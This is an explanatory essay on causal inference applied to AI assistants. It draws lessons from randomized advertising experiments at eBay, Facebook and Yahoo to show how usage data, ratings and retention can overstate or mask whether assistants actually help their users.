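# How to measure whether AI assistants help the people who use them

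## What does it mean to say that an AI assistant helped someone?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks when a person asks in ordinary language. People use them for work, schoolwork, medical questions and personal advice. An assistant helped someone if using it made things go better for that person than they would have gone without it. This is a claim about cause and effect, and most of the difficulty in testing it arises because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the assistant. Researchers in medicine, economics and online advertising faced this problem long before AI assistants existed, and they developed most of the methods for dealing with it.

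Suppose Ana is applying for a job as an office manager. She pastes her cover letter into an assistant, asks for a better one, likes the result, clicks the thumbs-up button and sends the letter. Three weeks later, the company offers her the job.

Nothing in the story shows that the assistant helped, though most people would say it did. Ana's approval is evidence about her own taste in letters, but a hiring manager made the decision, and may have skimmed the letter and gone straight to her work history. The offer is better evidence, since she wanted a job, but she might have got it with her own draft, perhaps because she was the only applicant with the right experience. The manager might even have found the new letter bland and hired her in spite of it.

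### Potential outcomes

Statisticians make the question exact with a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. Donald Rubin gave it wide currency in the social sciences from 1974, according to Cunningham's *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*. Let Y stand for the result that matters, here 1 if Ana gets the job and 0 if she does not. Y(1) is the result she would get with the assistant and Y(0) the result she would get without it. These are her two potential outcomes, and the causal effect of the assistant on Ana is the difference between them:

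effect on Ana = Y(1) − Y(0)

The effect is 1 if Ana would get the job only with the assistant, −1 if she would get it only without the assistant, and 0 if she would get it either way or fail either way. Ana used the assistant and got the job, so Y(1), her outcome with the assistant, is 1. Y(0), her outcome without it, could be 0, which would mean she got the job because of the assistant, or 1, which would mean the assistant made no difference.

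Y(0) is the outcome Ana would have had if she had sent her own draft. It is counterfactual because she used the assistant instead. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect itself. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." More detailed records don't solve the problem, because a full transcript, Ana's rating and the offer letter all describe only what happened when she used the assistant.

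Comparing Ana's application with her earlier ones doesn't show what would have happened without the assistant. Suppose she had sent five applications without it and heard nothing, then used it on the sixth and got the job. The sixth went to a different firm, and by then she had had more practice, so she might have got the job anyway. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) rejects the same reasoning about a person whose headache persists one day without aspirin and clears up another day with it. The person counts as a separate case on each day, with one potential outcome with aspirin and one without. Only two of these four outcomes are observed, and the headache that cleared up may have been about to pass anyway.

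Before-and-after comparisons work in some settings. In Holland's example, a person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on can fairly conclude that the switch turned it on. This assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark and that earlier flicks don't affect later ones. The equivalent assumptions are doubtful for people using assistants, because their circumstances change from week to week, and someone who has learned from an assistant how to write a cover letter still has that skill when she writes the next one alone.

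The notation also relies on two assumptions that Ding sets out. The first is that a person's outcome does not depend on whether other people get the treatment. This is false when applicants compete for one vacancy, because if the assistant improves all their letters equally, each applicant may be no better off than before. The second is that "the assistant" means one definite thing, but a free model and a paid one, or last year's version and this year's, may have quite different effects. "Without the assistant" also needs a definition, since Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether the assistant helps or harms someone can depend on what they would have done instead.

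### Average effects

Since individual effects are out of reach, researchers estimate averages over groups. Write E[ ] for an average, a vertical bar for "among", and Z = 1 for people who use the assistant and Z = 0 for people who do not. Two averages matter most:

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

average effect among users = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1]

The average effect across the whole population is the right measure for a school deciding whether to give an assistant to every pupil. The average effect among only the people who chose to use an assistant shows whether assistants help their users. The two usually differ because people tend to adopt a tool when they expect to gain from it. For example, a fluent writer who already has a good letter may never open the assistant, and would have gained little from it.

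Neither average describes any particular person. If an assistant raises three people's exam scores by 10 points and lowers seven other people's scores by 2 points, the average effect is a gain of 1.6 points, even though the assistant harmed most of the group. Holland warns that when effects vary this much, the average may be irrelevant to the one person somebody cares about, however carefully researchers estimate it.

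### The gap between users and non-users

The quickest way to look for an average effect is to compare people who use the assistant with people who do not. The observed gap between them is

E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0]

because users reveal their outcome with the assistant and non-users reveal theirs without it. Now subtract and add back the same quantity, E[Y(0) | Z = 1], which is how the users would have fared on their own. The total stays the same, but it falls into two parts:

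observed gap = { E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 1] } + { E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0] }

The first bracket is the average effect among users. The rest is selection bias, the difference there would be between users and non-users even if the assistant had no effect. Angrist and Pischke give this decomposition in *The Experimental Ideal*. It holds for any data because it is arithmetic.

Suppose that 80% of job seekers who use an assistant find work within three months, compared with 50% of those who don't. Suppose also that 70% of the users would have found work in that time without the assistant, perhaps because they are better educated or spend more time searching.

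| | Find work with the assistant | Find work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 80% (observed) | 70% (never observed) |
| Non-users | never observed | 50% (observed) |

The observed gap is 80 − 50 = 30 points. The effect on users is 80 − 70 = 10 points, and selection bias is 70 − 50 = 20 points. A company that advertised the 30-point gap as the benefit would be claiming three times the true effect.

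The company's records include the success rates of users (80%) and non-users (50%), but not the 70% rate that users would have had without the assistant. If that rate were 50%, the assistant would account for the whole 30-point gap. If it were 80%, the assistant would have had no effect on users' success rate, and if it were 85%, the assistant would have lowered it by 5 points, even though users still did 30 points better than non-users. The true effect of 10 points could mean that 10% of users found work because of the assistant and nobody missed a job because of it, or that 30% found work because of it and 20% missed a job they would otherwise have had.

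Selection bias arises when people's own behaviour determines whether they get a treatment and is also related to how they would fare without it. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which smoking marijuana has no effect on lifespan. Smokers and non-smokers in this example still have different average lifespans, because people who choose to smoke differ in other ways that affect their health.

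The bias can also hide a benefit. Angrist and Pischke use a 2005 health survey to compare Americans who had spent a night in hospital during the previous year with those who had not. People rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The hospital group reported worse health, averaging 2.79 against 2.07 for the rest. The obvious reason is that sick people go to hospital. Similarly, an assistant that attracts struggling students could look harmful even if it raised every user's marks, because its users could still get lower marks than non-users.

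Good decisions about who gets a treatment can produce the same illusion. Cunningham imagines ten cancer patients and a perfect doctor who knows how long each would live after surgery and after chemotherapy, and always picks the better option. The five surgery patients live an average of 4.4 years longer than they would have on chemotherapy. Yet they live an average of 0.4 years less than the five chemotherapy patients, because those five live 4.8 years longer on chemotherapy than the surgery patients would have (4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4). People who choose their tools sensibly do some of the same sorting themselves, so having well-informed users doesn't protect a comparison against selection bias.

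### Why random assignment works

Assigning the assistant at random removes the bias, because users no longer choose whether to have it. Suppose that 1,000 job seekers, all of the kind who would use an assistant, agree to let chance decide which 500 of them get one. The draw is unrelated to their education, their persistence or anything else about them. Without the assistant, both groups would therefore have had the same success rate on average, so the selection term becomes 70 − 70 = 0. About 350 of the 500 people without the assistant find work, which supplies the 70% rate that was missing before. About 400 of the 500 people with it find work, and the 10-point difference is entirely the assistant's effect.

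Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, write that randomization "breaks natural inclination". Comparing users with non-users of the same age and schooling accounts for those two traits, but random assignment also balances traits nobody recorded, such as motivation, luck and family connections. Ding calls this a much stronger guarantee than balance on observed traits. Because some people will ignore the assistant they receive, trials commonly compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, regardless of who used the assistant.

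Random assignment balances the groups on average, but in any one draw a few more strong candidates may land in one group. A confidence interval shows how far this kind of chance imbalance could have moved the result. With 500 people in each group, the 95% interval around the 10-point estimate runs from about 5 to 15 points. If researchers repeated the whole trial many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With only 50 people in each group, the interval around the same 10-point difference would run from roughly −7 to 27 points, which is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or moderate harm. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many people.

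A confidence interval accounts only for random error, so collecting more data makes a biased comparison more precise but no less biased. If a company compared a million users with a million non-users in the example above, the interval around the 30-point gap would be about a quarter of a point wide, and the true effect of 10 points would be far outside it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for trials of access to AI, offers a template for reporting such results. A report should state who took part, what task they did, what the comparison group had, which human outcome was measured and over what period, and how large the effect was, with its interval. Under this template, the result of the imaginary trial would be that access to this assistant raised the share of these job seekers who found work within three months by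 10 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 15), compared with searching without one. The trial would not support the much broader claim that "the assistant helps people find jobs."

### Proxies, users' estimates and outcomes

Random assignment shows whether a difference is causal, but not whether the study measured the right outcome. The evidence people offer about assistants varies widely in how well the outcome was chosen.

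Many measures of whether an assistant helped are proxies, which are easy to collect and stand in for the result the user cares about. Examples include thumbs-up ratings, time spent, messages sent and return visits. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe a system at Meta that predicts whether a user will start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. Product teams have good reason to track this, but users can return either because the assistant helped them or because it didn't. Ana might come back the same afternoon because the letter was excellent and she wants another, or because it got her job title wrong. Once she has the job, she may not come back for months. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls a sound causal result on a badly chosen measure "a credible answer to the wrong question".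 For example, a flawless randomized experiment on return visits would show how a new feature affects return visits, but not whether it helps users.

Users' own estimates of benefit address the question more directly than star ratings do. When Ana reports that the assistant saved her three hours, or that she would never have got the job without it, she is estimating Y(1) − Y(0). But she experienced only one of the two outcomes and has to imagine the other. The accuracy of her guess should depend on how much relevant experience she has. A clerk who wrote the same weekly summary by hand for years has a fair idea how long it takes, much as Holland's light-switch user knows what the room looks like with the switch off. Ana has no such experience with this job at this firm, and she never saw the other applications.

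Measured outcomes are results such as whether an applicant got the job, a diagnosis was correct, or a student passed. Somebody other than the user can usually check them, and they don't depend on how the user felt about the conversation. But they are slow and expensive to collect, and they have to be chosen carefully. A student's essay may earn a higher mark because the assistant made it longer and more fluent, which would be little evidence that the student now writes better. The right outcome also depends on what the person wanted. An invitation to interview is the outcome itself for someone who wants interview practice, but only a proxy for someone who wants a job. Even a clear outcome, such as a job offer, can't show what the assistant contributed unless it is compared with the results of similar people who applied without one.

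## How did advertising come to overstate its own effects?

Online advertisers had a clear outcome to measure, a purchase, and unusually good records of it. A shop could see which ad a visitor had clicked, what the click had cost and whether the visitor then bought anything. Many advertisers concluded that they could measure an ad's effect from these records alone. But, as with Ana's job offer, nobody had observed what the same people would have done without the ads. When a few companies switched ads off at random to find out, effects that had looked enormous turned out to be small, and sometimes too small to detect.

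### Attribution

Attribution means crediting a sale to an ad because it came before the sale. The common last-click rule gives all the credit to the ad the customer clicked most recently. Suppose Ben sees a banner for running shoes on Monday and clicks another ad for them on Wednesday. On Friday he types the shop's name into a search engine, clicks the ad at the top of the page and buys the shoes. Last-click attribution credits the whole sale to Friday's search ad. Other rules split the credit, including one that Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015) describe in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, which gives 40% each to the first and last ads and divides the remaining 20% among the ads in between.

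Under any of these rules, the shares add up to the whole sale, so the rules don't account for the possibility that Ben would have bought the shoes anyway. A company may still need such a rule to decide which website to pay, but it is a mistake to assume that the ads caused all the sales credited to them. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) quotes advice containing this mistake that Google was giving advertisers in March 2013. Google told them to calculate their return on investment by taking the revenue from sales made through their ads, subtracting the cost of the ads and dividing the result by that cost.

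Attribution can also miss sales that an ad caused, because people may see an ad, never click it and buy later. Lewis and Reiley ran an experiment at Yahoo with 1.6 million customers of a large North American retailer, whom they matched to Yahoo accounts. They estimated that 78% of the ads' effect on sales came from people who never clicked, and 93% from purchases in physical shops. Counting only online purchases that followed a click would have missed nearly all of the effect.

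### Why targeting makes the error larger

Advertisers try to show ads to people who are likely to buy. Search ads appear when somebody types a query about the product. Display ads, such as banners, go to people whose age, interests or browsing history suggest they might want the product, and "retargeting" shows ads to people who have already looked at it.

Suppose a shoe shop's ad raises the chance of a purchase this week by half a percentage point for anyone who sees it. Without the ad, 8% of recent visitors to the shop's website would buy this week, compared with 1% of everyone else. If the shop shows the ad only to recent visitors, 8.5% of the people who see it buy, compared with 1% of the people who don't. The gap is 7.5 points, fifteen times the true effect, and 7 of those points are selection bias.

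Advertisers usually express such results as lift, the causal effect as a percentage of what would have happened anyway. The true lift here is 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 6%, but comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't gives an apparent lift of 750%. If the shop gets better at finding eager customers and picks out a group of whom 20% would buy without the ad, the apparent lift rises to 1,950%, while the true lift falls to 2.5%.

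Software that chooses an ad's audience can make the same mistake at scale. Lewis and colleagues report that some systems don't distinguish the people most likely to buy from the people whom an ad would cause to buy, so they spend money on customers who were about to buy anyway. Yet in 2008 the president of comScore, a large supplier of data on online advertising, called measuring an online ad's effect on sales "straightforward". The method compared the purchases of people who had seen the ad with those of people who had not, and gave estimates of improvements as large as 300%.

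### The eBay experiments

Search engines usually show paid links above unpaid ones, and advertisers pay only when somebody clicks their link. In 2012 eBay was bidding on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations. Three economists in its research group turned off some of the ads to test whether they were worth their cost.

Blake and colleagues began with brand keywords, meaning searches that included the word "eBay", such as "ebay shoes". People who type this probably already intend to visit eBay, and an unpaid link to the site usually appears just below the ad. In March 2012 eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept buying them on Google. Clicks from Microsoft's search engine to eBay were 5.6% lower after the change, but most of that fall was seasonal. Blake and colleagues adjusted for this with difference in differences, a method that subtracts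 the change in a comparison group, here mainly traffic from Google, from the change in the group of interest. The remaining loss was 0.5% of all clicks, or about 1.5% of the paid clicks, because nearly everyone who would have clicked the ad used the free link instead.

The standard error of that estimate implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 4% of all clicks to a gain of about 3%, and the test had no randomly chosen control group. So in January 2013 eBay stopped brand ads in 8 of Germany's 16 states, chosen at random. In their 2015 supplement, Blake and colleagues estimated that the ads had a slightly negative effect on sales, indistinguishable from zero. With only 16 states, though, the test could easily have missed an effect of about 1%.

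The larger experiment covered all the other keywords, such as "cell phone" or "used gibson les paul". These ads had a better chance of working, because a person looking for a guitar might not think of eBay. Google lets advertisers choose which of the 210 US television market regions their ads appear in. The economists randomly selected 133 regions and divided them into groups of 68 and 65 with similar sales histories. A coin flip decided which group would lose its ads. For 60 days eBay stopped bidding on non-brand keywords in the 68 chosen regions, which accounted for about 30% of its US traffic.

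In those regions, the sales that eBay's records attributed to paid search fell by over 72%. They didn't fall to zero, partly because Google sometimes gets users' locations wrong. The difference in total sales between regions implied that the entire programme of non-brand ads added 0.66% to sales, with a 95% interval from about −0.4% to 1.7%. If the ads had caused all the sales credited to them, total sales should have dropped noticeably as well.

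Blake and colleagues then compared the return on investment from this experiment with the return an analyst would have calculated without the experiment. A return of 0% means the ads earned back exactly what they cost.

| Method | Estimated return on investment |
|---|---|
| Simple regression of revenue on ad spending | over 4,100% |
| The same, with controls for region and date | over 1,400% |
| Experiment | −63% (95% interval −124% to −3%) |

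The simple regression used data from before the experiment, when a 10% rise in ad spending went with a rise of about 9% in revenue. This was largely because shoppers' demand drove both. eBay paid by the click, so its spending rose automatically when more people were searching for things to buy, and those people also bought more. Controls for region and date cut the estimate by more than half by removing steady differences between regions and nationwide changes over time, but they could not remove the effect of local surges in demand.

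A return of −63% means that each dollar of advertising brought in about 37 cents of revenue. The ads needed to raise sales by about 1.8% to break even, which is just above the top of the interval, so the experiment could rule out a profit but not a small positive effect on sales. The loss is more certain than its exact size, because Blake and colleagues had to use public estimates of eBay's spending and revenue. An alternative calculation in their supplement, done in dollars instead of percentages, gives −80%.

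The ads did work for some customers, though this was not visible in the average. More new users registered in regions with ads, and people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year bought more. The effect was also larger among people who had not bought anything from eBay for a long time. Customers who had made at least three purchases in the previous year hardly responded. Blake and colleagues conclude that search ads work by giving people information, and regular customers already knew what eBay sold. But those regular customers also clicked on ads, and they accounted for most of the spending. Even people who bought more than 50 times a year made about 4% of their purchases after clicking a paid link, so under attribution regular customers looked like some of the campaign's best results.

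The experiment also showed that clicks are a poor proxy for sales. When eBay stopped its non-brand ads, the fall in total clicks was about 58% of the fall in paid clicks, so more than half of the paid clicks had been visits that eBay would not have had without the ads. Google's own experiments had put this share at about 89%. But a shopper may go back and forth between Google and eBay several times before making one purchase, and most of eBay's extra clicks produced no extra sales.

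### Activity bias

Even without deliberate targeting, online ads reach some people more than others. A person who spends longer online on a given day will see more ads, and will also make more searches, visit more sites and buy more things. Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't can therefore overstate the ad's effect, an error Lewis and colleagues call activity bias.

One of their examples is a one-day campaign for a national brand on Yahoo's website. Among people who saw the ad, searches for keywords related to the brand roughly doubled that day and then dropped back. Searches rose by almost as much in a randomly chosen control group, whose members saw an unrelated ad. People in both groups had been unusually active online that day, which was how they came to see an ad on Yahoo. The ad itself increased searches by 5.1%, but without the control group an advertiser would naturally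 have credited it with the whole rise. Blake and colleagues, citing the 2011 paper that first reported this work, give a similar experimental figure of 5.4% and note that a regression without the control group had put the increase between 871% and 1,198%.

Comparing people with themselves a day earlier doesn't solve this problem, because their activity changes from day to day. In another of the experiments, people were much more likely to open an account with an online broker on the day they saw an ad, even when the ad was for something else.

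The bias can also make an ad look less effective than it is. In the Yahoo experiment with the retailer, Lewis and Reiley set aside their control group and compared customers who had seen the ads with customers who happened not to. This comparison suggested that the ads had reduced sales, and the apparent reduction was three times as large as the increase measured in the experiment. Heavy Yahoo users saw more of the ads, but they had bought less from this retailer even before the campaign. An analyst without the control group could not have corrected the estimate by shrinking it, because it had the wrong sign.

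### The Facebook comparison

An obvious response is to collect more data about each person and compare similar people. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this approach on 663 pairs of treatment and control groups from 563 advertising experiments at Facebook, run in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment included over 7 million people.

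In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. Whenever the advertiser's ad won the automated auction for a space on a control user's screen, Facebook showed the runner-up ad instead, so the control group saw what it would have seen without the campaign. In the median experiment, about 23% of the test group never saw the ad, so the researchers scaled the results to give the effect on the people who did.

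Then they put the control groups aside and tried to recover the same effects from the test groups alone, by comparing people who had seen the ad with people who hadn't. This is the position of an advertiser who runs an ordinary campaign. To make the comparison fair they used more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, recent activity, past dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's own prediction of whether the user would respond to the ad. They applied two methods:

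- Propensity matching uses these facts to estimate each person's chance of seeing the ad. It sorts people into bands with similar chances, compares those who saw the ad with those who didn't within each band, and averages the differences.
- Double machine learning trains one model to predict who will see the ad and another to predict who will buy. It uses both to strip out whatever the recorded facts can explain, and treats the link that remains between seeing the ad and buying as the ad's effect. Each model makes predictions only for people whose data it was not trained on, so that it can't simply memorize them.

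The researchers measured outcomes at early steps towards a purchase (such as viewing a page), middle steps (such as putting an item in a basket), and late steps (mostly purchases themselves).

| Median lift | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods were usually more accurate than a raw comparison, but neither was accurate enough to rely on. An advertiser couldn't correct the estimates by dividing them by a standard factor, because the errors varied too much between campaigns. For one group of late-step results, the experiments showed a lift of about 4%, while the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ranged from −62% to 41%.

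Adjustment of this kind works only if, among people with the same recorded facts, seeing the ad is unrelated to how likely they were to buy anyway. The researchers could not be sure of that from Facebook's records. Facebook's system chose ads through a vast number of auctions, using predictions that it updated continually, while the researchers had only snapshots, with many of the facts about each user recorded on the Sunday before a campaign began. If somebody started looking for a sofa on Wednesday, the system could show them sofa ads on Thursday, but in the Sunday snapshot that person would look the same as someone with no interest in sofas. Gordon and colleagues believe that fixing this would require storing the details of every auction, which would be very expensive, and that better models would not make up for the missing data. Consistent with this explanation, both methods did worse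 on campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

The problem is harder because most advertising effects are small. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, a profitable campaign raises average spending by 35 cents per customer, while the standard deviation of spending across customers is $75. The ad accounts for about 0.0005% of the variation in sales. An unrecorded difference between people who saw the ad and people who didn't could hide the ad's effect even if it accounted for only 0.01%.

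Gordon and Zettelmeyer took part-time jobs at Facebook to get access to the data, and Moakler was an employee who owned shares in its parent company. Facebook has some interest in the conclusion that advertisers need experiments, since it supplies those experiments. But the results also show that common methods greatly exaggerate the effects of its ads.

### Objections to the eBay result

Other advertisers had reasons to doubt that eBay's experience applied to them. eBay was one of the best-known names on the internet, and a search for "eBay" is a clear sign that someone already means to go there. Coviello, Gneezy and Goette (2017), in *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*, repeated the brand-keyword test with Edmunds.com, a car website with some 700 employees. They stopped its brand ads in a random half of the 210 US regions. This time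 more than half of the paid traffic disappeared. *An experiment to estimate the effectiveness of branded search ads*, a VoxEU column about the study, puts the loss at about 72% in regions where the site had relied most on these ads, and suggests that the missing visitors probably went to competitors who had bid on the name "Edmunds".

The Edmunds experiment measured visits, and eBay had lost visits from its non-brand ads without losing many sales. Still, the experiment is good evidence that eBay's brand result doesn't extend to every large company. Competition probably explains part of the difference, since hardly anyone was bidding against eBay for its own name. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, cite experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a competitor that gained the top position took roughly a fifth of the clicks.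 If a company in that situation doesn't buy the ad, a rival's ad takes the top position, so buying it has a larger effect.

Search marketers also argued that eBay's ads were bad. Search Engine Land's *eBay's "Paid Search Is Ineffective" Study Gains Buzz And Skeptics, Again* cites eBay ads that appeared on searches for winning lottery numbers and for pink roses in a vase. That is a fair reason to expect better-run campaigns to earn a return above −63%. But bad ads don't explain why the regression estimated a return of over 4,100%, since both figures describe the same ads.

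A stronger complaint in the same article is that the calculation left out the future value of new customers. Matt Ackley, who had managed eBay's search advertising in the 2000s, argued that the return on an ad should include part of what the customers it brought in spend over the years. Blake and colleagues accept that their figure covers only the short term, but they doubt that long-term gains would change the result much, because most of the money went on people who already used the site. They did not calculate what a new customer was worth, so the experiment doesn't show whether ads aimed only at new customers would have been profitable.

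None of this evidence suggests that advertising in general has no effect. Gordon and colleagues examined 1,673 results. Of these, 70% were statistically significant, and nearly all of those were positive. Many of the rest came from experiments too small to detect a modest effect.

### How other advertisers reacted

The *Harvard Business Review* reported eBay's results on 11 March 2013, and the BBC, *The Economist* and other outlets followed. eBay stopped buying brand ads. Rao and Simonov used Bing's records from October 2011 to May 2015 to see whether other firms did the same. They compared 395 firms that, like eBay, rarely faced competing ads on their own names with 145 firms that usually did. The news was much more relevant to the first group, whose brand advertising fell by about 11% relative to the second. Most of that change came from roughly one firm in ten giving up brand ads altogether,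 while the rest kept buying them.

Some firms that kept advertising on their own names may have been right to do so. Competitors were 8.4 percentage points more likely to advertise on a firm's name when the firm did not, and firms whose ads seemed to keep rivals away were less likely to stop advertising.

A firm that was unsure could have run its own test by pausing its ads. Rao and Simonov looked for the abrupt changes in advertising that such tests would produce and found them no more common after the news than before, at about 2% of firms in any given week. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), an earlier study of 15 experiments at Facebook, similarly notes that few online campaigns used randomized trials.

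Of the 395 firms without much competition, 72% had changed their advertising abruptly at least once, so they could have measured its effect by comparing their traffic before and after. Rao and Simonov made that comparison and found that firms whose ads had apparently done almost nothing were just as likely to be advertising in the final months of the data as firms whose ads had clearly brought in visitors.

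Rao and Simonov suggest that the people who could have tested the ads had little reason to want the answer, although their data can't confirm this. A marketing manager who proves that an ad was useless saves the company money, but also reveals a past mistake and may lose part of next year's budget. Useless ads on searches for the firm's own name can even improve a manager's reports. In one of Rao and Simonov's examples, a click costs 6 cents on these searches and 80 cents on others. If a fifth of the searches are for the firm's name, the average cost per click is 32 cents. The whole search budget then looks like a bargain, because it includes so many cheap clicks from people who were already on their way to the site.

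## Can usage data show that an assistant helps?

Many people who open an assistant already intend to do the task they ask about, just as most people who type a shop's name into a search engine were going there anyway. A student who asks ChatGPT about her essay at nine in the evening has usually decided to finish it that night, and might well have done so without help. The company that runs the assistant can see when she arrived, what she asked, how long she stayed and whether she came back the next day. If it counts her finished essay as one of the assistant's successes, it repeats the mistake of last-click attribution, which credits a sale to the last ad or link the customer clicked, even if the customer would have bought anyway.

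Activity bias carries over too, because busy people use more tools and also get more done. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives a clear example from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The paper is mainly about AI tools, but as a check it also examines two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines. In the first week after developers took up GitHub Pro, their commits (saved sets of changes to a program) rose by 137% relative to a matched group. For Docker, the rise was 413%. Most of the increase disappeared within about five weeks. In the long run, GitHub Pro had no effect, while Docker users' commits settled about 23% higher. Developers seem to take up new tools at the start of a burst of work, so an analyst who looked only at the first week would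 have attributed the burst to the tool.

### Differences from advertising

Small unrecorded differences between people can hide the effect of an ad, but they can be less serious for assistants, which can have much larger effects. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted AI agents that write code alongside them were still making 109% more commits about half a year later. Even if the whole 23% for Docker were bias, most of that increase would remain, and a small unrecorded difference can't easily explain a doubling. But this is only reassuring when the effect is large, and an assistant's effect on somebody's health or happiness could easily be smaller than the existing differences between users and non-users.

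Users also decide whether to use an assistant, often task by task. Ana uses one for her cover letter but not when she phones a former colleague for a reference. Comparing the tasks she does with the assistant to those she does without it therefore doesn't remove selection bias, because she uses it for the tasks that suit it.

An online shop's records also include the purchase, while an assistant's records usually end with the conversation and so miss what people do next, such as searching on Google. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) tracks these later searches by linking volunteers' browsing records to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Iannelli and Ai work at Scrunch AI, a company that analyses how assistants affect shoppers. When an assistant recommended a brand to people who had not recently looked at it, 7.2% of them searched for it on Google in the following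 week, compared with 2.9% in matched earlier weeks. Searches for similar brands that the same answer didn't name rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

But joining the records didn't remove selection bias. Many mentions were of brands that people already used, such as "your Netflix download", and visits to the named brands' sites had started rising before the answer appeared. Iannelli and Ai reduced this problem by excluding existing customers, but they couldn't rule out that a sudden wish to buy a particular watch had prompted both the conversation and the search.

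### The bias can run either way

Advertising records usually make an ad look more effective than it is, because advertisers target likely buyers. Assistants attract a more mixed group. Suppose an assistant raises every user's exam mark by 5 points. Some of its users are keen students who would average 80 without it, and the others are struggling students who would average 50. Students who don't use it average 65.

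| Share of users who are keen | Users' average mark | Gap from non-users |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76 | +11 |
| 50% | 70 | +5 |
| 30% | 64 | −1 |

The true effect is 5 points in every row. The middle row gives the right answer only because the two kinds of selection happen to cancel out. If a marketing campaign brought in more struggling students, the assistant would appear to get worse even though it hadn't changed.

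Loneliness could affect data about companion chatbots in the same way. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, how much they confided in them, and how satisfied, lonely and supported they felt.

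Heavy users at the first survey tended to be heavy users at the second. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's well-being a year earlier. It was also associated with less time spent with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that less in-person time mainly explains the link between use and well-being, but their estimates don't support this conclusion well. For intensity of use, the part of the association that ran through in-person time was −0.02 standard deviations. The remaining part was larger, at −0.06, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

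The timing makes it hard to tell what caused what. Use at the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. The negative association came from answers about use, in-person time and well-being that people all gave in the second survey. Someone whose relationship ended in the eighth month might have become unhappy, seen fewer friends and turned to a chatbot, which might have done no harm or even made the year more bearable. Adjusting for well-being at the start of the year can't account for a breakup that happened later.

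The study also had no group of people who had never used the service, since everyone had been on it for more than a month. 63% of the original participants didn't return, and heavier users and happier people were more likely to drop out. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but that can't fully account for unrecorded reasons for leaving. The surveys are good evidence that heavy use tends to persist and that, among the people who returned, heavier current users were less happy, but they can't show how those people would have felt without the chatbots.

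### The case for engagement

Companies still have a reasonable argument for tracking engagement. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and expects the people ChatGPT helps to subscribe for the long term.

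Somebody who has used an assistant for a year has tried it on many tasks, and can stop or switch to a competitor. If they keep paying, they presumably think they are better off with it. They are judging by their own standards, which may include things no researcher would measure, such as dreading paperwork less. People have little reason to pay for something if losing it would make no difference to them, so a subscription reflects the user's estimate of Y(1) − Y(0). Clicking on an ad is free and reveals much less. The argument is most convincing when users can check the results quickly and often, as programmers can by running their code.

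Continued use is weaker evidence that an assistant helps when people return out of habit. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using the chatbots by the second survey, and those who had started as heavy users were more likely to have continued. Retention data would make them look like the service's most satisfied customers, yet heavier use at that point was associated with lower well-being. Subscriptions can also renew without anyone deciding they are worth the money.

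Dependence creates a different problem, because it can raise what people will pay without making them better off. Suppose Ana writes letters of quality 6 out of 10 on her own and 7 with an assistant. After a year without practice, she can manage only 4 on her own. If she lost the assistant now, her letters would get 3 points worse, so she might pay more for it than before, although her letters are only 1 point better than before she used it. Willingness to pay depends on what someone would lose by stopping today, which can be more than they gained by starting.

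Users also can't put a value on effects they never notice. A person who follows bad tax advice may not discover the mistake for years, and may renew their subscription in the meantime. An assistant that persuades someone with chest pain to go to hospital may save that person's life, but the logs would contain only one short conversation.

Finally, a company can present almost any change in usage as good news. Less time in a product is often a sign that it worked, as OpenAI points out, but people also spend less time with a product when they give up on it. A company that wants to use usage figures as evidence should decide in advance which change would count against the product.

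### Counting finished work

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, argues in *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) that businesses should measure the work AI accomplishes, not only seats bought, active users and renewals. In her proposal, a team first defines what "done" means, such as a contract reviewed accurately and on time. It then divides the full cost, including employees' time, human review and rework, by the number of tasks that met that standard.

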